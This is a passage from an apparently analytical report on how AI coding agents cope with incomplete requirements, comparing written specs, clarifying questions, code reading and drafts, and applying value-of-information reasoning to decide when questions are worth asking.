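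Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and compared the good runs with the bad ones. When the requirements were spread over several messages, the best runs were only somewhat worse than when the model had them all at the start, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to fill gaps with assumptions and write a full solution too early, then keep building on it after the user had contradicted it. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and their long replies added more assumptions.

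In this experiment, nobody told the models that more information was coming. A coding agent instructed to ask first, as in SWE-Clar, should be less likely to commit to an early solution. Li and colleagues also let agents alternate between asking and coding, and these agents did worse than those that asked all their questions first, as one would expect if early code is part of the problem.

Laban and colleagues tested a remedy that resembles writing a spec, in which the user repeats all the requirements in one message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o's average over four kinds of task rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, about halfway to the 93.0% it scored with complete instructions. Given the same list in a new conversation, it scored 90.9%. These results give some support to Anthropic's advice to start a fresh session once the interview is over. The new session has the requirements without the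 abandoned attempts, which seem to mislead the model even after the user has restated everything. However, the tests used short chat tasks, and an agent that has read through a large project also loses useful knowledge when it starts again.

### Newer models

The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Laban's team has since repeated it with GPT-5 and later models, and the average drop shrank only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Results improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. The Decoder cites a post on X and doesn't name the models that improved, so it's unclear whether the strongest ones have nearly solved the problem for code.

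Training can reduce the drop. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, report losses of up to 65% when information arrives over several turns. They trained a model to keep a short running summary of what it had learned instead of rereading the growing conversation. The model did much better in multi-turn conversations, including on harder mathematics and long documents that it hadn't trained on. They did not train it on programming tasks, so it is unknown whether the method would help a coding agent.

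Results for the newest coding agents are harder to interpret. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) turns existing coding tasks into sessions in which a simulated user adds requirements as the work goes on. Some requirements concern the code, and others concern how the agent works or reports, such as an explanation for a student. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing both the original task and the additions in 48% of the 100 tasks. But the researchers looked for tasks that a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, solved in their original form and failed with the simulated user. The low scores partly reflect that selection, and they don't measure how much Astra would gain from having the additions at the start.

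### What the complete requirements include

GPT-6 Astra compiled the complete requirements in SWE-Clar from the whole recorded conversation, so unlike a specification that a client wrote before work began, they include points that the client raised only later and others that the model inferred from the context. On average, 69.2% of the requirements that clients added after their first request appeared in the first quarter of the recorded conversation. Li and colleagues don't know when coding began in those projects, but some of the later requirements were probably reactions to a first version.

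The shop owner could not have written such a document on the first day. It would be like a spec for the export written after the accountant had complained about the deleted orders and a manager had tried to add pounds to euros. Luna's 75 jobs are therefore closer to an upper limit for a written spec than to a typical result. None of these experiments had an agent build from a spec that a client wrote unaided. Questions might beat that kind of spec, since an agent that reads the database can ask about the second currency, which an owner writing alone may forget.

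The complete requirements also contain everything the tests need, including how to start the program and the exact form of its output. A real client may not care whether a web address ends in "export" or "download", but in SWE-Clar the wrong choice fails the job. Li and colleagues told the agents to ask about such details, and some of the gain from asking, and from having all the requirements at the start, must come from knowing these details. Raghavendra and colleagues' results have the same problem, because several of their simulated user's corrections concern exact names that an owner reading the finished page would never see.

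The simulated users differ from real ones in ways that bias the results in both directions. They know every answer and don't forget what they said, and in SWE-Clar they never change their minds. Raghavendra and colleagues cite studies finding that simulated users can be too cooperative and make agents look more successful than they are. Laban and colleagues likewise expect larger losses with real people, who may never mention a requirement. On the other hand, SWE-Clar's client doesn't volunteer anything, whereas a real owner asked about deleted orders might well add that the accountant also needs the tax number. The nitpicker avoids long interviews and often leaves decisions to the agent, so even an agent that asked excellent questions could not learn every requirement before coding.

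In SWE-Clar, the agents code directly from the record of their conversation, without first writing up the answers as a draft for the client to correct. The interview-first workflow includes that step, which might recover some of the missing 26 jobs, because a client who reads the draft can notice what the agent never asked about. The experiment with repeated requirements suggests that a clean summary would also help. Nobody has yet compared an interview alone, an interview with a corrected draft, and complete requirements on the same jobs.

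Li and colleagues ran all three conditions only on GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, which ranked joint seventh and last, respectively, among the nine models. Stronger models may lose less by having to ask. GPT-6 Astra correctly explained about two thirds of the requirements that its code failed to meet, compared with a third for Luna, so many of Astra's errors seem to be coding mistakes that better information would not prevent. But a correct answer in one run doesn't prove that the agent used that information when coding in the other, and Astra was also among the models that left much of the hidden information undisclosed. Only a run with complete requirements would show how many of its 33 failed jobs would then succeed.

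## Which kinds of missing information each method supplies

The experiments that compare asking with complete requirements treat all hidden requirements alike, but a real user can supply some much more easily than others. The shop's owner could name the export's columns from memory, would have to think about two million rows, and has no reason to mention a date format that another export already uses. Who has the answer when work starts largely determines whether a spec, a question, a look at the code or a draft fills the gap. A draft here is either a spec written by the agent or a first version of the software.

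### Who has the answer

A written spec supplies, with little effort, the answers that the owner knows and would think to write down. Most owners who described the export in half a page would list the columns and say that the file should match the filter on the screen. A clarifying question would get the same answers but takes an extra exchange. Reading the code helps little, because the agent can see the thirty columns in the database but not which ones the managers want.

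The owner knows other answers but wouldn't think to mention them. The managers-only rule seems too obvious to write down, and the owner forgets that the accountant needs deleted orders because they picture only the managers using the file. If the owner writes the spec alone, it will probably omit both points. A specific question or a draft can bring them out. The code can mislead the agent about deleted orders, because the orders page hides them.

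Some decisions need no input from the owner because the code already settles them. If the shop exports its stock list with dates like 2026-04-03, the agent should copy that format. Asking the owner takes their attention and may produce a worse answer, since they could misremember the format. Putting the format in the spec does no harm at first, but it can go out of date.

Nobody has ever tried to export two million rows, so nobody has decided what should happen, and there is no answer to look up. A spec template with a heading for large volumes, a question that sets out the options, or a draft that states a choice can only prompt the owner to decide. The mixed currencies are a similar case, although the agent has to read the database to find the problem.

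Finally, some gaps appear only once coding begins. R5 in the export's spec tells the server to email the manager a link when the file is large. While writing that part, the agent has to choose how long the link works and whether anyone who receives the forwarded email can open it. If anyone can, the link defeats R4, the rule that only managers may obtain the file. An experienced engineer might have foreseen this, but an owner who has never built such a link would not. Only a question during the work, or a look at a first version, can settle it with the owner. (An owner who changes the goal after seeing the software presents a separate problem.)

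Entries marked "tested" in the table have some experimental support, though in several cases that support is narrower than the entry itself. The others rest on argument or on what practitioners report.

| Who has the answer | In the CSV example | Written spec | Question | Reading the code | Showing a draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, who would write it down | The columns | Supplies it (tested) | Supplies it, at the cost of an exchange (tested) | Seldom enough (tested) | Lets the user catch slips |
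| The user, who wouldn't think to say it | Only managers may export; the accountant needs deleted orders | Usually omits it | Supplies it if the question is specific (tested) | May suggest the wrong answer | Often brings it out, because the user recognises the mistake |
| The existing code | The date format of the stock list | Repeats it, and may go out of date | Wastes the user's time | Supplies it, though agents overlook some of it (tested) | Shows what the agent found |
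| Nobody yet | Two million rows; mixed currencies | Helps only if writing makes the user decide | Can prompt a decision | Can reveal the gap but not the answer | Can prompt a decision, or a careless yes |
| Nobody until coding begins | How long the emailed link works | Omits it | Supplies it only during the work (tested) | Can reveal the gap as work proceeds (tested) | A working version reveals some of it |

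The same decision can belong in different rows for different shops. If there is no stock list to copy, the owner has to choose the date format and may never have thought about it. Sometimes neither the owner nor the agent has the answer. For example, the accountant's program may accept only files with a tax code in the first column, and the owner may have to telephone the accountant to find that out.

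### What bug reports leave out

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) instead sorts the information missing from bug reports by what it is about. The researchers took 112 SWE-bench reports that expert reviewers had judged seriously incomplete and grouped the reviewers' reasons into six categories. Another 50 reports required no new category.

The table lists each category, the share of the 112 reports that lacked it, and the weight the researchers assigned to it, which is explained below. The last column classifies each category by who has the answer.

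| Category | What is missing, for example | Reports that lack it | Weight | Who probably has the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message, or the line where the program crashed | 65% or 33% | 0.340 | The user, who can copy it |
| Implementation details | Which functions to change, and how | 37% | 0.184 | The code, or a programmer on the project |
| Version and environment | The Python version | 3% | 0.163 | The user, who can look it up |
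| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 12% | 0.143 | The user |
| Expected behaviour | The correct return value | 33% or 65% | 0.105 | The user |
| External references | The documentation behind a dead link | 15% | 0.065 | A third party |

Two rows have two figures each because the April 2026 version of *Asking What Matters* contradicts itself. Its table of categories lists error information as missing from 65% of the reports and expected behaviour from 33%, but its text reverses these figures in two places. The five sample reports in the appendix fit the text slightly better, since four lack expected behaviour and three lack error information, but five reports are too few to show which figures are correct.

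The discrepancy affects one of the study's main conclusions, that what reporters most often omit is not what agents most need. According to the text, reporters most often omit expected behaviour, which has a low weight, but according to the table they most often omit error information, which has the highest. In that case, the conclusion would depend mainly on version and environment information, which is missing from only about three of the 112 reports.

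To measure how much missing information mattered, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 label the categories of information in each of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, then rewrite each report three times, leaving out different categories each time. An agent running on Seed OSS 36B, an open model, attempted 700 of the rewrites and could not ask questions. It solved 43.8% of the bugs with the original reports and 23.7% with the rewrites.

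The weights come from Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides credit for a result among contributors by averaging what each one adds in every possible combination. The researchers trained three statistical models to predict the agent's success from the categories that a report still contained. They then calculated how far each category moved the prediction on average and scaled the results to add up to 1. A weight therefore shows how strongly a category is associated with success.

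The ranking is weak because the categories' confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues call the order an indicative trend. The prediction models may also have learned less than it appears. The researchers report that the models were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. But the agent failed on 76.3% of the rewritten reports, so always guessing failure would be right 76.3% of the time on those runs. Unless the models learned from a different mixture of runs, the list of categories improved the predictions only a little.

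The weights also don't carry over directly to the export, because error information and reproduction steps have nearly half the total weight, and an unbuilt feature has neither. Expected behaviour has a low weight, probably because a bug report often implies it. A report of a crash, for example, implies that the program shouldn't crash. In a request for a new feature, however, expected behaviour is nearly everything the owner has to describe.

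### What makes a question answerable

Even a relevant question may not get a useful answer from the user. To see which questions users can answer, the same researchers had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 shortened reports. GPT-5 then judged a question answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't.

The answerable questions differed from the others in four ways:

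- They asked for something the user could copy or see, such as an error log, and not for the order in which hidden parts of the program ran.
- They asked for an exact value. "Which Python version?" has an answer, but "What is the optimal version?" doesn't.
- They asked for little at a time, such as a ten-line script that shows the fault and not a description of the whole system.
- They asked for something the user could do at once, such as running the tests and pasting the output.

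The differences were modest, with median effects between 0.07 and 0.11 on a measure where 0 means no effect. The advice still suits the shop, because the owner can say which program the accountant opens the file in, or send last year's file. If asked how the server should read rows from the database, the owner won't know and will either guess or tell the agent to decide.

Asking more questions did not reliably help. As the number of questions rose, the user could answer a smaller share of them, and the agent's success levelled off. The researchers therefore trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask fewer and better questions. It learned from about 3,000 examples and then from a reward with four equal parts, which measured whether its questions avoided repeating the report, were specific to it, had answers in the original report, and concerned the categories with high weights.

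In the test, each model asked all its questions at once, a simulated user answered them from the original report, and the same agent as before wrote the fix.

| Who asked the questions | Questions per report | Bugs solved (of 250 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the original report | none | 41.6% |

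CLARITI and GPT-5 effectively tied, with CLARITI solving three more bugs while asking two fewer questions per report. Only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable, so CLARITI probably got about one useful answer per report and GPT-5 about two. CLARITI seems to have made up for getting fewer answers by asking for more useful information, as 26.4% of its questions concerned error information, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

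A version of CLARITI trained without the reward for high-weight categories solved 32.0% of the bugs, so the weights seem to be useful even if their exact order is wrong. Equal weights, which the researchers did not try, might have worked as well. Without the reward for answerable questions, the model solved only 24.4%, barely more than the agent solved with no questions.

This definition of answerability penalises some of the questions that would help the shop most. The judge treats a question as unanswerable if the answer isn't in the original report. An owner who has never considered two million rows has no answer to copy or look up, so a model trained this way would learn not to ask about that case. Avoiding such questions may be sensible for a bug, where the person who reported it usually knows what went wrong but not how to fix it. For a new feature, a question the owner can't yet answer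 may be the one that leads them to decide.

### Goals, constraints, inputs and context

In *LHAW* (2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues used four categories of missing information that apply to new features as well as bugs. They derived these by noting which kinds made agents fail at tasks in a simulated software company.

| Dimension | What is unclear | In the CSV example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, and what counts as finished | The file format and the columns |
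| Constraint | The rules, limits and selection criteria | The exclusion of deleted orders; the limit of 50,000 rows |
| Input | Where to find the data, file or system | The database table that holds the orders |
| Context | Terms, business rules and customs that an outsider wouldn't know | Only managers handle addresses; some totals are in euros |

These dimensions describe what the missing information concerns, not who has it. For example, the deleted orders and the 50,000-row limit are both constraints, but the owner knows about the deleted orders and has yet to decide the row limit. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that the dimensions also gain or lose value at different speeds as the work goes on.

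Pu and colleagues built their tasks in three steps. First, a language model picked out the pieces of information in a complete task description and scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality and for guessability. Criticality measured how badly the task would fail if the agent used a wrong value. Guessability measured whether the agent could recover the right value, with 0.5 for something it could find by looking, such as a file in a folder. The priority of a piece was its criticality multiplied by one minus its guessability. For the export, the rule about managers might score 1 for criticality and 0 for guessability, for a priority of 1. A less important date format that the agent could look up might score 0.5 on both, for a priority of 0.25.

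In the next step, the model removed one or two of these pieces. Agents then attempted each shortened task several times, and the researchers sorted the tasks by how the attempts ended:

- A gap is outcome-critical if every attempt fails.
- It is divergent if at least one attempt succeeds but the attempts end differently.
- It is benign if the attempts all end in the same successful result, which means that the agent reliably filled the gap by itself.

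Comparing several attempts at a task is a more reliable way to judge a gap in the instructions than asking a language model whether a sentence looks ambiguous. If the date format were missing and only some attempts copied the one in the stock list, the gap would be divergent. If every attempt found the orders table without being told its name, the missing name would be benign.

Pu and colleagues discarded a fourth group, in which every attempt gave the same wrong result and a language model judged that this result did what the shortened request asked. In their example, removing the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request for all users. Discarding these cases was reasonable, since the agent had no sign that anything was missing, but the deleted orders are one of them in kind. Without its last clause, R1 covers every order that matches the filter, so an agent can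 follow it exactly and still deliver the wrong file. LHAW therefore leaves out the gaps that an agent is least likely to notice.

The final set has 285 shortened tasks from three existing benchmarks. The table shows the models' average success rate, counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts passed. In the last column, the agents could question a simulated user who knew the missing information.

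| Tasks | Complete description | Shortened description | Shortened, with questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Missing information hurt the programming tasks least, partly because 35 of the 100 had benign gaps, compared with 20 of the 100 tool tasks. Another reason is probably that a project's code contains many of the answers, whereas office work has fewer places to look. Counting any success in three attempts also overstates how well the agents would do for the shop's owner, who would normally get one attempt.

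The option to ask questions helped on programming tasks mainly when the agent used it. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, and its success rate on the 31 tasks with outcome-critical gaps rose from 0% to 71%, about the same as with complete descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its attempts, and its success rate on those tasks barely rose, from 45% to 48%. Claude succeeded 45% of the time without asking, so a gap that stops some agents may not stop others.

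The programming task results for each dimension are consistent with the table of who has the answer. Averaged over the four models, agents that couldn't ask succeeded on 61% of the tasks with a missing goal, 75% with a missing constraint, 81% with missing context and 84% with a missing input. An agent can often find an input by searching the project, but only the user can say what to produce. But on the tool tasks, agents did badly with missing inputs (35% to 49%) and well with missing context (75% to 92%). Whether an agent can find missing information therefore depends on what it has access to as well as on the dimension.

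The effects of questions on individual dimensions are too noisy to use for most of the models. Gemini 3 Flash never asked anything on the programming tasks, yet when it had the option to ask, its success rate fell by 8 points for constraints and rose by almost 17 for context. Those changes must come from chance or from the option itself. The context group seems to contain about a dozen tasks, so two tasks can move its success rate by 17 points. Only GPT-5.2's gains for goals and constraints, about 26 points each, clearly exceed this noise.

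Pu and colleagues compared deleting a detail with replacing it with vague words, such as "a specific shade of blue" instead of the colour code. With Gemini 3 Flash on the office tasks, success was 29.6% when the detail was deleted and 19.2% when the wording was vague. They explain that phrases such as "the file" often lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a complete omission may be easier to notice. The comparison covers only one model and one kind of work. If it holds for specs, a line in the export's spec such as "use a suitable date format" would be worse than no line at all, because it reads as though somebody had dealt with the matter.

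### Which entries have evidence behind them

The best-supported entries are for answers the user has. Li and colleagues tested questions on new software, so their experiment is the closest to a feature request. They ran two models under three conditions: with only the request and the files, with the chance to ask questions, and with every requirement. Both models passed far more jobs when they could ask than when they had only the request and the files, and more still when given every requirement. This supports the first-row entries for specs, questions and code. *Ambig-SWE*, *Asking What Matters* and LHAW also found that questions recover part of the missing information, on tasks that mostly involve repairing existing code.

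However, none of these experiments can distinguish the first row from the second. A simulated user withholds a requirement because its instructions say to, whereas an owner omits one because it seems too obvious or never came to mind. This matters little when the question is specific. If an agent asks who may export, the simulated user reads "managers" from its list, and the owner probably gives the same answer. It matters more when the agent asks a vague question, such as whether anything else is important. A simulated user with the complete requirements may well give a useful answer, but a real owner would say no. The entry is therefore sound for specific questions, but nobody has tested how much real users leave out of a spec or how often a draft reminds them of it.

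Another experiment tests how much agents get from reading the code alone. For Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, ten experienced software engineers described what they need to know before they start work and which omissions cause the most mistakes. The researchers turned their answers into six kinds of unstated requirement, and found an average of 4.5 such requirements in each of 163 tasks from real projects:

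- what the change should do and how far it should reach
- the business rules involved
- the technical setting
- the interfaces, meaning how other programs will call the code
- the project's structure and naming
- the precise meaning of its data

One task was to fix a program that removed spaces when it imported tab-separated files. Its description omitted the requirement that the program handle comma-separated files as before.

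Three coding agents, each run with six models and no user to ask, solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. They were best at working out what a change should do and how far it should reach, and worst at project structure, interfaces and the meaning of data. Judging by its work, Codex recognised only about 42% of the requirements about structure and the same share of those about data. Claude Code's weakest area was structure, at 54%. Agents therefore seem to overlook much that they could find by reading.

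The figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers worked out the unstated requirements partly from the change the project's developers had accepted, which the agents couldn't see. Some of those requirements may have been known only to the developers. In the import example, the developers may have been free to fix comma-separated files too. An agent would have had to ask about such a requirement, so it belongs in the second row of the table. Zhou and colleagues also had a language model decide from the record of each run whether the agent had recognised a requirement, so it may have missed some that the agent took into account without mentioning them. Only 50 of the 163 tasks add a feature, and the results don't separate those from the bug fixes.

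The fifth row has only indirect support. Trinh and colleagues built their tasks around gaps that an agent can find only by exploring, not by inspecting the initial request, but annotators created those gaps before the agent began. The question of how long an emailed link should work arises only after somebody decides to send a link, so a benchmark that fixes its requirements in advance can't contain it.

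The fourth row, for decisions nobody has made, is based only on argument and practitioners' accounts. Li and colleagues left out design work, and where a client had changed a requirement, they kept the version the client finally confirmed, so their simulated client never weighs options. The entries for drafts and for writing a spec are based on what volunteers told Agarwal and colleagues in interviews about clarifying their own intent.

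## When a question is worth asking and when it comes too late

Even a question that gets a useful answer takes the user's time. The shop's owner has to stop other work, understand the question, decide, and pick up where they left off. A question is worth asking when the mistake it could prevent would waste more time than answering takes. The later the agent asks, the less time the answer can save, because it can't recover time already spent on a wrong guess.

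### The break-even rule

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether large exports should download in the browser or arrive by email, and thinks the browser is more likely. Let p be the chance that this guess is wrong, R the time needed to redo the work built on it, and Q the time needed to ask and answer the question.

- If the agent guesses, the expected cost is p × R, because the rework happens only when the guess is wrong.
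- If the agent asks, the cost is Q, whatever the answer.

The agent should therefore ask when p × R is greater than Q. Suppose a guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a wrong guess means 40 minutes of rework. Guessing then leads to 8 minutes of rework on average, so a question that takes 3 minutes saves 5 minutes on average, even though the guess would be right four times out of five. The break-even chance of a wrong guess is Q divided by R, here 3/40 or 7.5%, so the agent should ask unless it is more than 92.5% sure.

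If the agent has a 40% chance of guessing the date format wrong but can fix the mistake in 5 minutes, guessing adds 2 minutes of work on average, so the agent should guess. The email justifies a question even though the agent is more sure about it than about the date.

All three quantities in the rule must be in the same unit, and a minute of the agent's time is worth less than a minute of the owner's. If the owner values 40 minutes of agent work at 4 of their own, the expected loss from guessing falls to 0.8 minutes of the owner's time, and the question is no longer worth asking. Rework usually takes some of the owner's time too, though, because somebody has to notice the mistake, explain it and check the new version.

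The user may also be unable to answer. In the bug-fixing experiment in *Asking What Matters*, users could answer only about 37% of the questions. At that rate, a question whose answer would save 8 minutes saves just under 3 on average, so asking about email saves roughly as much time as it takes.

The hardest number to estimate is p. An agent that has overlooked the two currencies in the database in effect treats p as zero, so the rule can't help. The tests in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* suggest that agents also give little weight to R.

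### The value of information

The rule is a simple case of a theory that Ronald Howard of Stanford published in 1966 in *Information Value Theory*. He showed how to calculate the value of removing or reducing an uncertainty by combining its probability with its economic effect on a decision. The value of an answer is how much it improves the best decision a person can make.

*Value of Information* (2026) applies this to agents based on language models. For a question q, the calculation is:

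VOI(q) = (average over the possible answers of the best expected result after each answer) − (best expected result without asking)

The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value and asks the question with the highest remainder. It repeats this after every answer and starts work once no question has a positive remainder. In the example, the agent's best guess loses 8 minutes on average and a correct answer would reduce the loss to zero, so the question is worth 8 minutes, or 5 after the 3-minute penalty.

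A question has no value if every answer leads to the same code, however uncertain the agent is about the answer. Suppose the agent can't tell which of two equally good libraries the owner would prefer, and the owner doesn't care. A fifty-fifty choice between them is more uncertain (1 bit) than the choice between browser and email (0.72 bits), but asking about it gains nothing.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called REVOIR that estimates these values as it works. A language model proposes several things the user might mean, simulates the answer each would produce, and estimates how much that answer would improve the result. On ambiguous factual questions, methods that asked in order to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times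 as many questions.

When the simulated user could correct a finished answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. The break-even rule predicts this, because easy corrections make R small. Ordinary reasoning models did not make this adjustment on their own, and raising reasoning effort above a low setting led them to ask very few questions. None of these tests involved programming.

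There are also ways to limit a loss without asking. *The Value of Information in War*, an article that credits Howard with the theory, gives the example of a 10% chance of heavy rain that would ruin a $500 suit, an expected loss of $50. If an umbrella costs $20 (an invented price), a careful person would buy one. A perfect forecast would then save only the $20 on the nine days in ten without heavy rain, or $18 on average, rather than the $50 that the expected loss suggests.

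The agent can sometimes make a wrong guess quicker to fix instead of asking. Putting the rule about deleted orders in one clearly named setting might take an extra minute and cut a later change to 5 minutes. With a 20% chance of a wrong guess, the expected time is 2 minutes (1 + 0.2 × 5), less than the 3 minutes for the question. The agent should still tell the owner about the setting so they know where to change the rule.

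### How an answer loses value

Suppose the agent starts building the browser download and only later considers asking about email. Let C be the share of the 40 minutes of work it has already done based on the guess. An answer can now prevent only the remaining work from being wasted, so the question is worth asking if p × R × (1 − C) is greater than Q. The table uses the same invented numbers.

| Share already built on the guess | Expected saving from the answer | Saving after the 3-minute question |
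|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 25% | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 50% | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| 62.5% | 3 minutes | 0 |
| 75% | 2 minutes | −1 minute |
| 90% | 0.8 minutes | −2.2 minutes |

Once the agent is more than 62.5% of the way through the task, the drawbacks of asking a question outweigh the benefits, even if the same question would have been worth asking earlier. The agent would do better to finish and let the owner react to the result.

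A question loses value as the agent builds if the owner would notice a wrong guess after delivery and have the agent redo the work anyway. A question that prevents harm keeps most of its value until release. For example, a wrong guess about who may export the customer list can go unnoticed until somebody misuses the list. Suppose the chance of misuse is 5% and dealing with it would take the owner two working days, or 960 minutes. The question is then worth 48 minutes, and nearly as much after the agent has finished the code, because no harm happens until the shop releases the export.

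### Supplying the answer at fixed points

Gulati and colleagues measured how the value of an answer changes during a run, using 84 tasks from LHAW, each with a shortened description that lacks a goal, a constraint, an input or some context. Of these, 36 involve software tools, 30 are office work and 18 are programming.

The researchers first counted how many actions each model needed with the complete task description. They then gave it a shortened description and supplied the missing detail in a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions. One message read, "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measured the effect of timing separately from their skill at asking. Each model also attempted every task with the complete description, and again with the shortened one and no added detail. Each condition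 had three attempts, for a total of more than 6,000 runs, and a task counted as solved if at least one of the three attempts passed.

The researchers expected the value of an answer at time t to stay within a limit:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

This works like the calculation for the export, but with a gain in the success rate instead of minutes saved. Suppose an answer at the start would raise the success rate from 40% to 80%. Once half the work that depends on it is committed, the answer can add at most 20 percentage points, and it may add less because fitting old work to a new answer also takes effort. Gulati and colleagues predicted that the committed share of the work would rise quickly for goals, which affect nearly every step, and more evenly for inputs.

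They define C as the share of the actions taken so far that depend on the missing detail, but this definition needs correcting. If the first action depended on the goal, C would already be 1 and the answer worthless, even though the agent had only one action to redo. The limit makes sense if C is instead a share of all the work that will depend on the answer. They also didn't measure C, so their results show how the value of answers changes but don't test the limit.

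The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Each row pools the results of three or four models.

| Missing detail | Complete description | Answer at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Tool use: input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Programming: goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Programming: constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |
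| Programming: input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Programming: context | 67 | 92 | 92 | 67 | 92 | 92 | 75 |

On the tool tasks, an answer about the goal helped almost as much 10% of the way through as at the start, but it lost most of its value by 30% and was useless by 70%. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and without an answer the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When they learned at 10% that the user wanted CSV, they produced it from the start. When they learned it at 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

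The tool tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the first message, at the 10% mark, arrived after one action, or two in the longest tasks. In a programming session of 100 actions, the 10% mark would come after ten. The result supports settling the goal before starting, but it doesn't show that an agent can wait until a tenth of the way through any run to ask.

Gulati and colleagues also conclude that answers about inputs stay useful until about halfway through a task. But when the answer came at 30% or 50%, the success rate was only three percentage points higher than with no answer, a difference of about one of the 28 combinations of task and model. On the office tasks, timing made little difference because the agents failed most of them even with the complete description.

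### Late answers about code

The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that an answer of any kind arriving after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. On the tool tasks, late answers about goals scored within a point of no answer. Answers about inputs did visibly worse than no answer at 90%, and answers about context did worse at 70%, but the context figures come from only five combinations of task and model. On the programming tasks, even answers at 90% raised success, from 46% to 71% for goals, from 56% to 68% for constraints and from 63% to 75% for inputs.

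If the limit on the value of information (VOI) holds, at most about a third of the programming work that depended on the goal was past recovery at the 90% point. When the goal was missing, a complete description raised success by 37 points, and an answer at the 90% point still raised it by 25.

This is probably because an agent can edit code. The limit applies when nobody can undo committed actions, which is true of a sent email but not of an unreleased export. Wang and Liu recommend that agents work in separate branches or other isolated copies of a project so the team can undo their changes. An agent that learns late about the accountant's deleted orders can still change the query and the tests.

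The correction still takes work that a success rate doesn't measure. Gulati and colleagues counted the actions the agent took before the answer that it would not have taken with a complete description. In the programming tasks, the count grew from 0.7 when the answer came at 10% to 10.4 when it came at 90%. They treat these figures as upper limits because some of the extra actions were useful exploration.

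An agent can spend the first third of a session reading the shop's code without committing to either answer about email. It commits when it makes the first edit that depends on the answer, so it loses nothing by reading first if it asks before that edit.

The programming results are rough, however, with only 18 tasks and 12 to 31 combinations of task and model per row. In the last row, agents with no answer did better than agents with the complete description, which can only be noise. Some tasks took a single action with the complete description, so all five messages arrived after the first action, which made late answers look better than they were. The 90% mark may also fall earlier in an agent's run than it sounds, because an agent that lacks a detail may need more actions than one that has it.

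Under a stricter statistical test, answers gave a reliable gain only on tasks that agents always failed without the missing detail, only when that detail was a goal or constraint, and only when it arrived within the first 30% of the run. With so few tasks, the test can easily miss real gains from later answers. The safest reading is that early answers are better, but a late answer about code is still better than none when the agent can change the code.

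Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on office tasks in which agents were warned that critical information might be missing and could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through.

The researchers' conclusion that no model asks at the best time is too strong, because both averages fall within the period they recommend for asking about inputs, and their narrow period for asking about goals comes from the tool tasks. On the office tasks, the timing of an answer about the goal made no measurable difference. Still, a model that has done two fifths of the work before its first question is probably asking later than it needs to.

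### Asking before coding or throughout

Being able to ask during the work may not always help, even though the agent can still ask everything at the start. Free information never makes an ideal decision-maker's expected result worse if a question changes only what the agent knows, and not the available actions or their results. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues state this condition. Coding between questions breaks it because each answer arrives in a project that the agent has already changed.

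Li and colleagues used the 100 Upwork jobs in SWE-Clar to compare their standard arrangement, in which the agent asks all its questions before coding, with one in which it can alternate between asking and coding and keeps its existing code as it learns more.

| Model | Arrangement | Jobs passed | Understanding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Questions before coding | 49% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Questions throughout | 26% | 59.0% |
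| GLM-5.3 Flash | Questions before coding | 39% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Questions throughout | 13% | 50.9% |

Luna passed 30 jobs when it asked first but failed them when it could ask throughout. The reverse happened on 7 jobs. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the counts were 29 and 3. Differences this lopsided are very unlikely to be due to chance.

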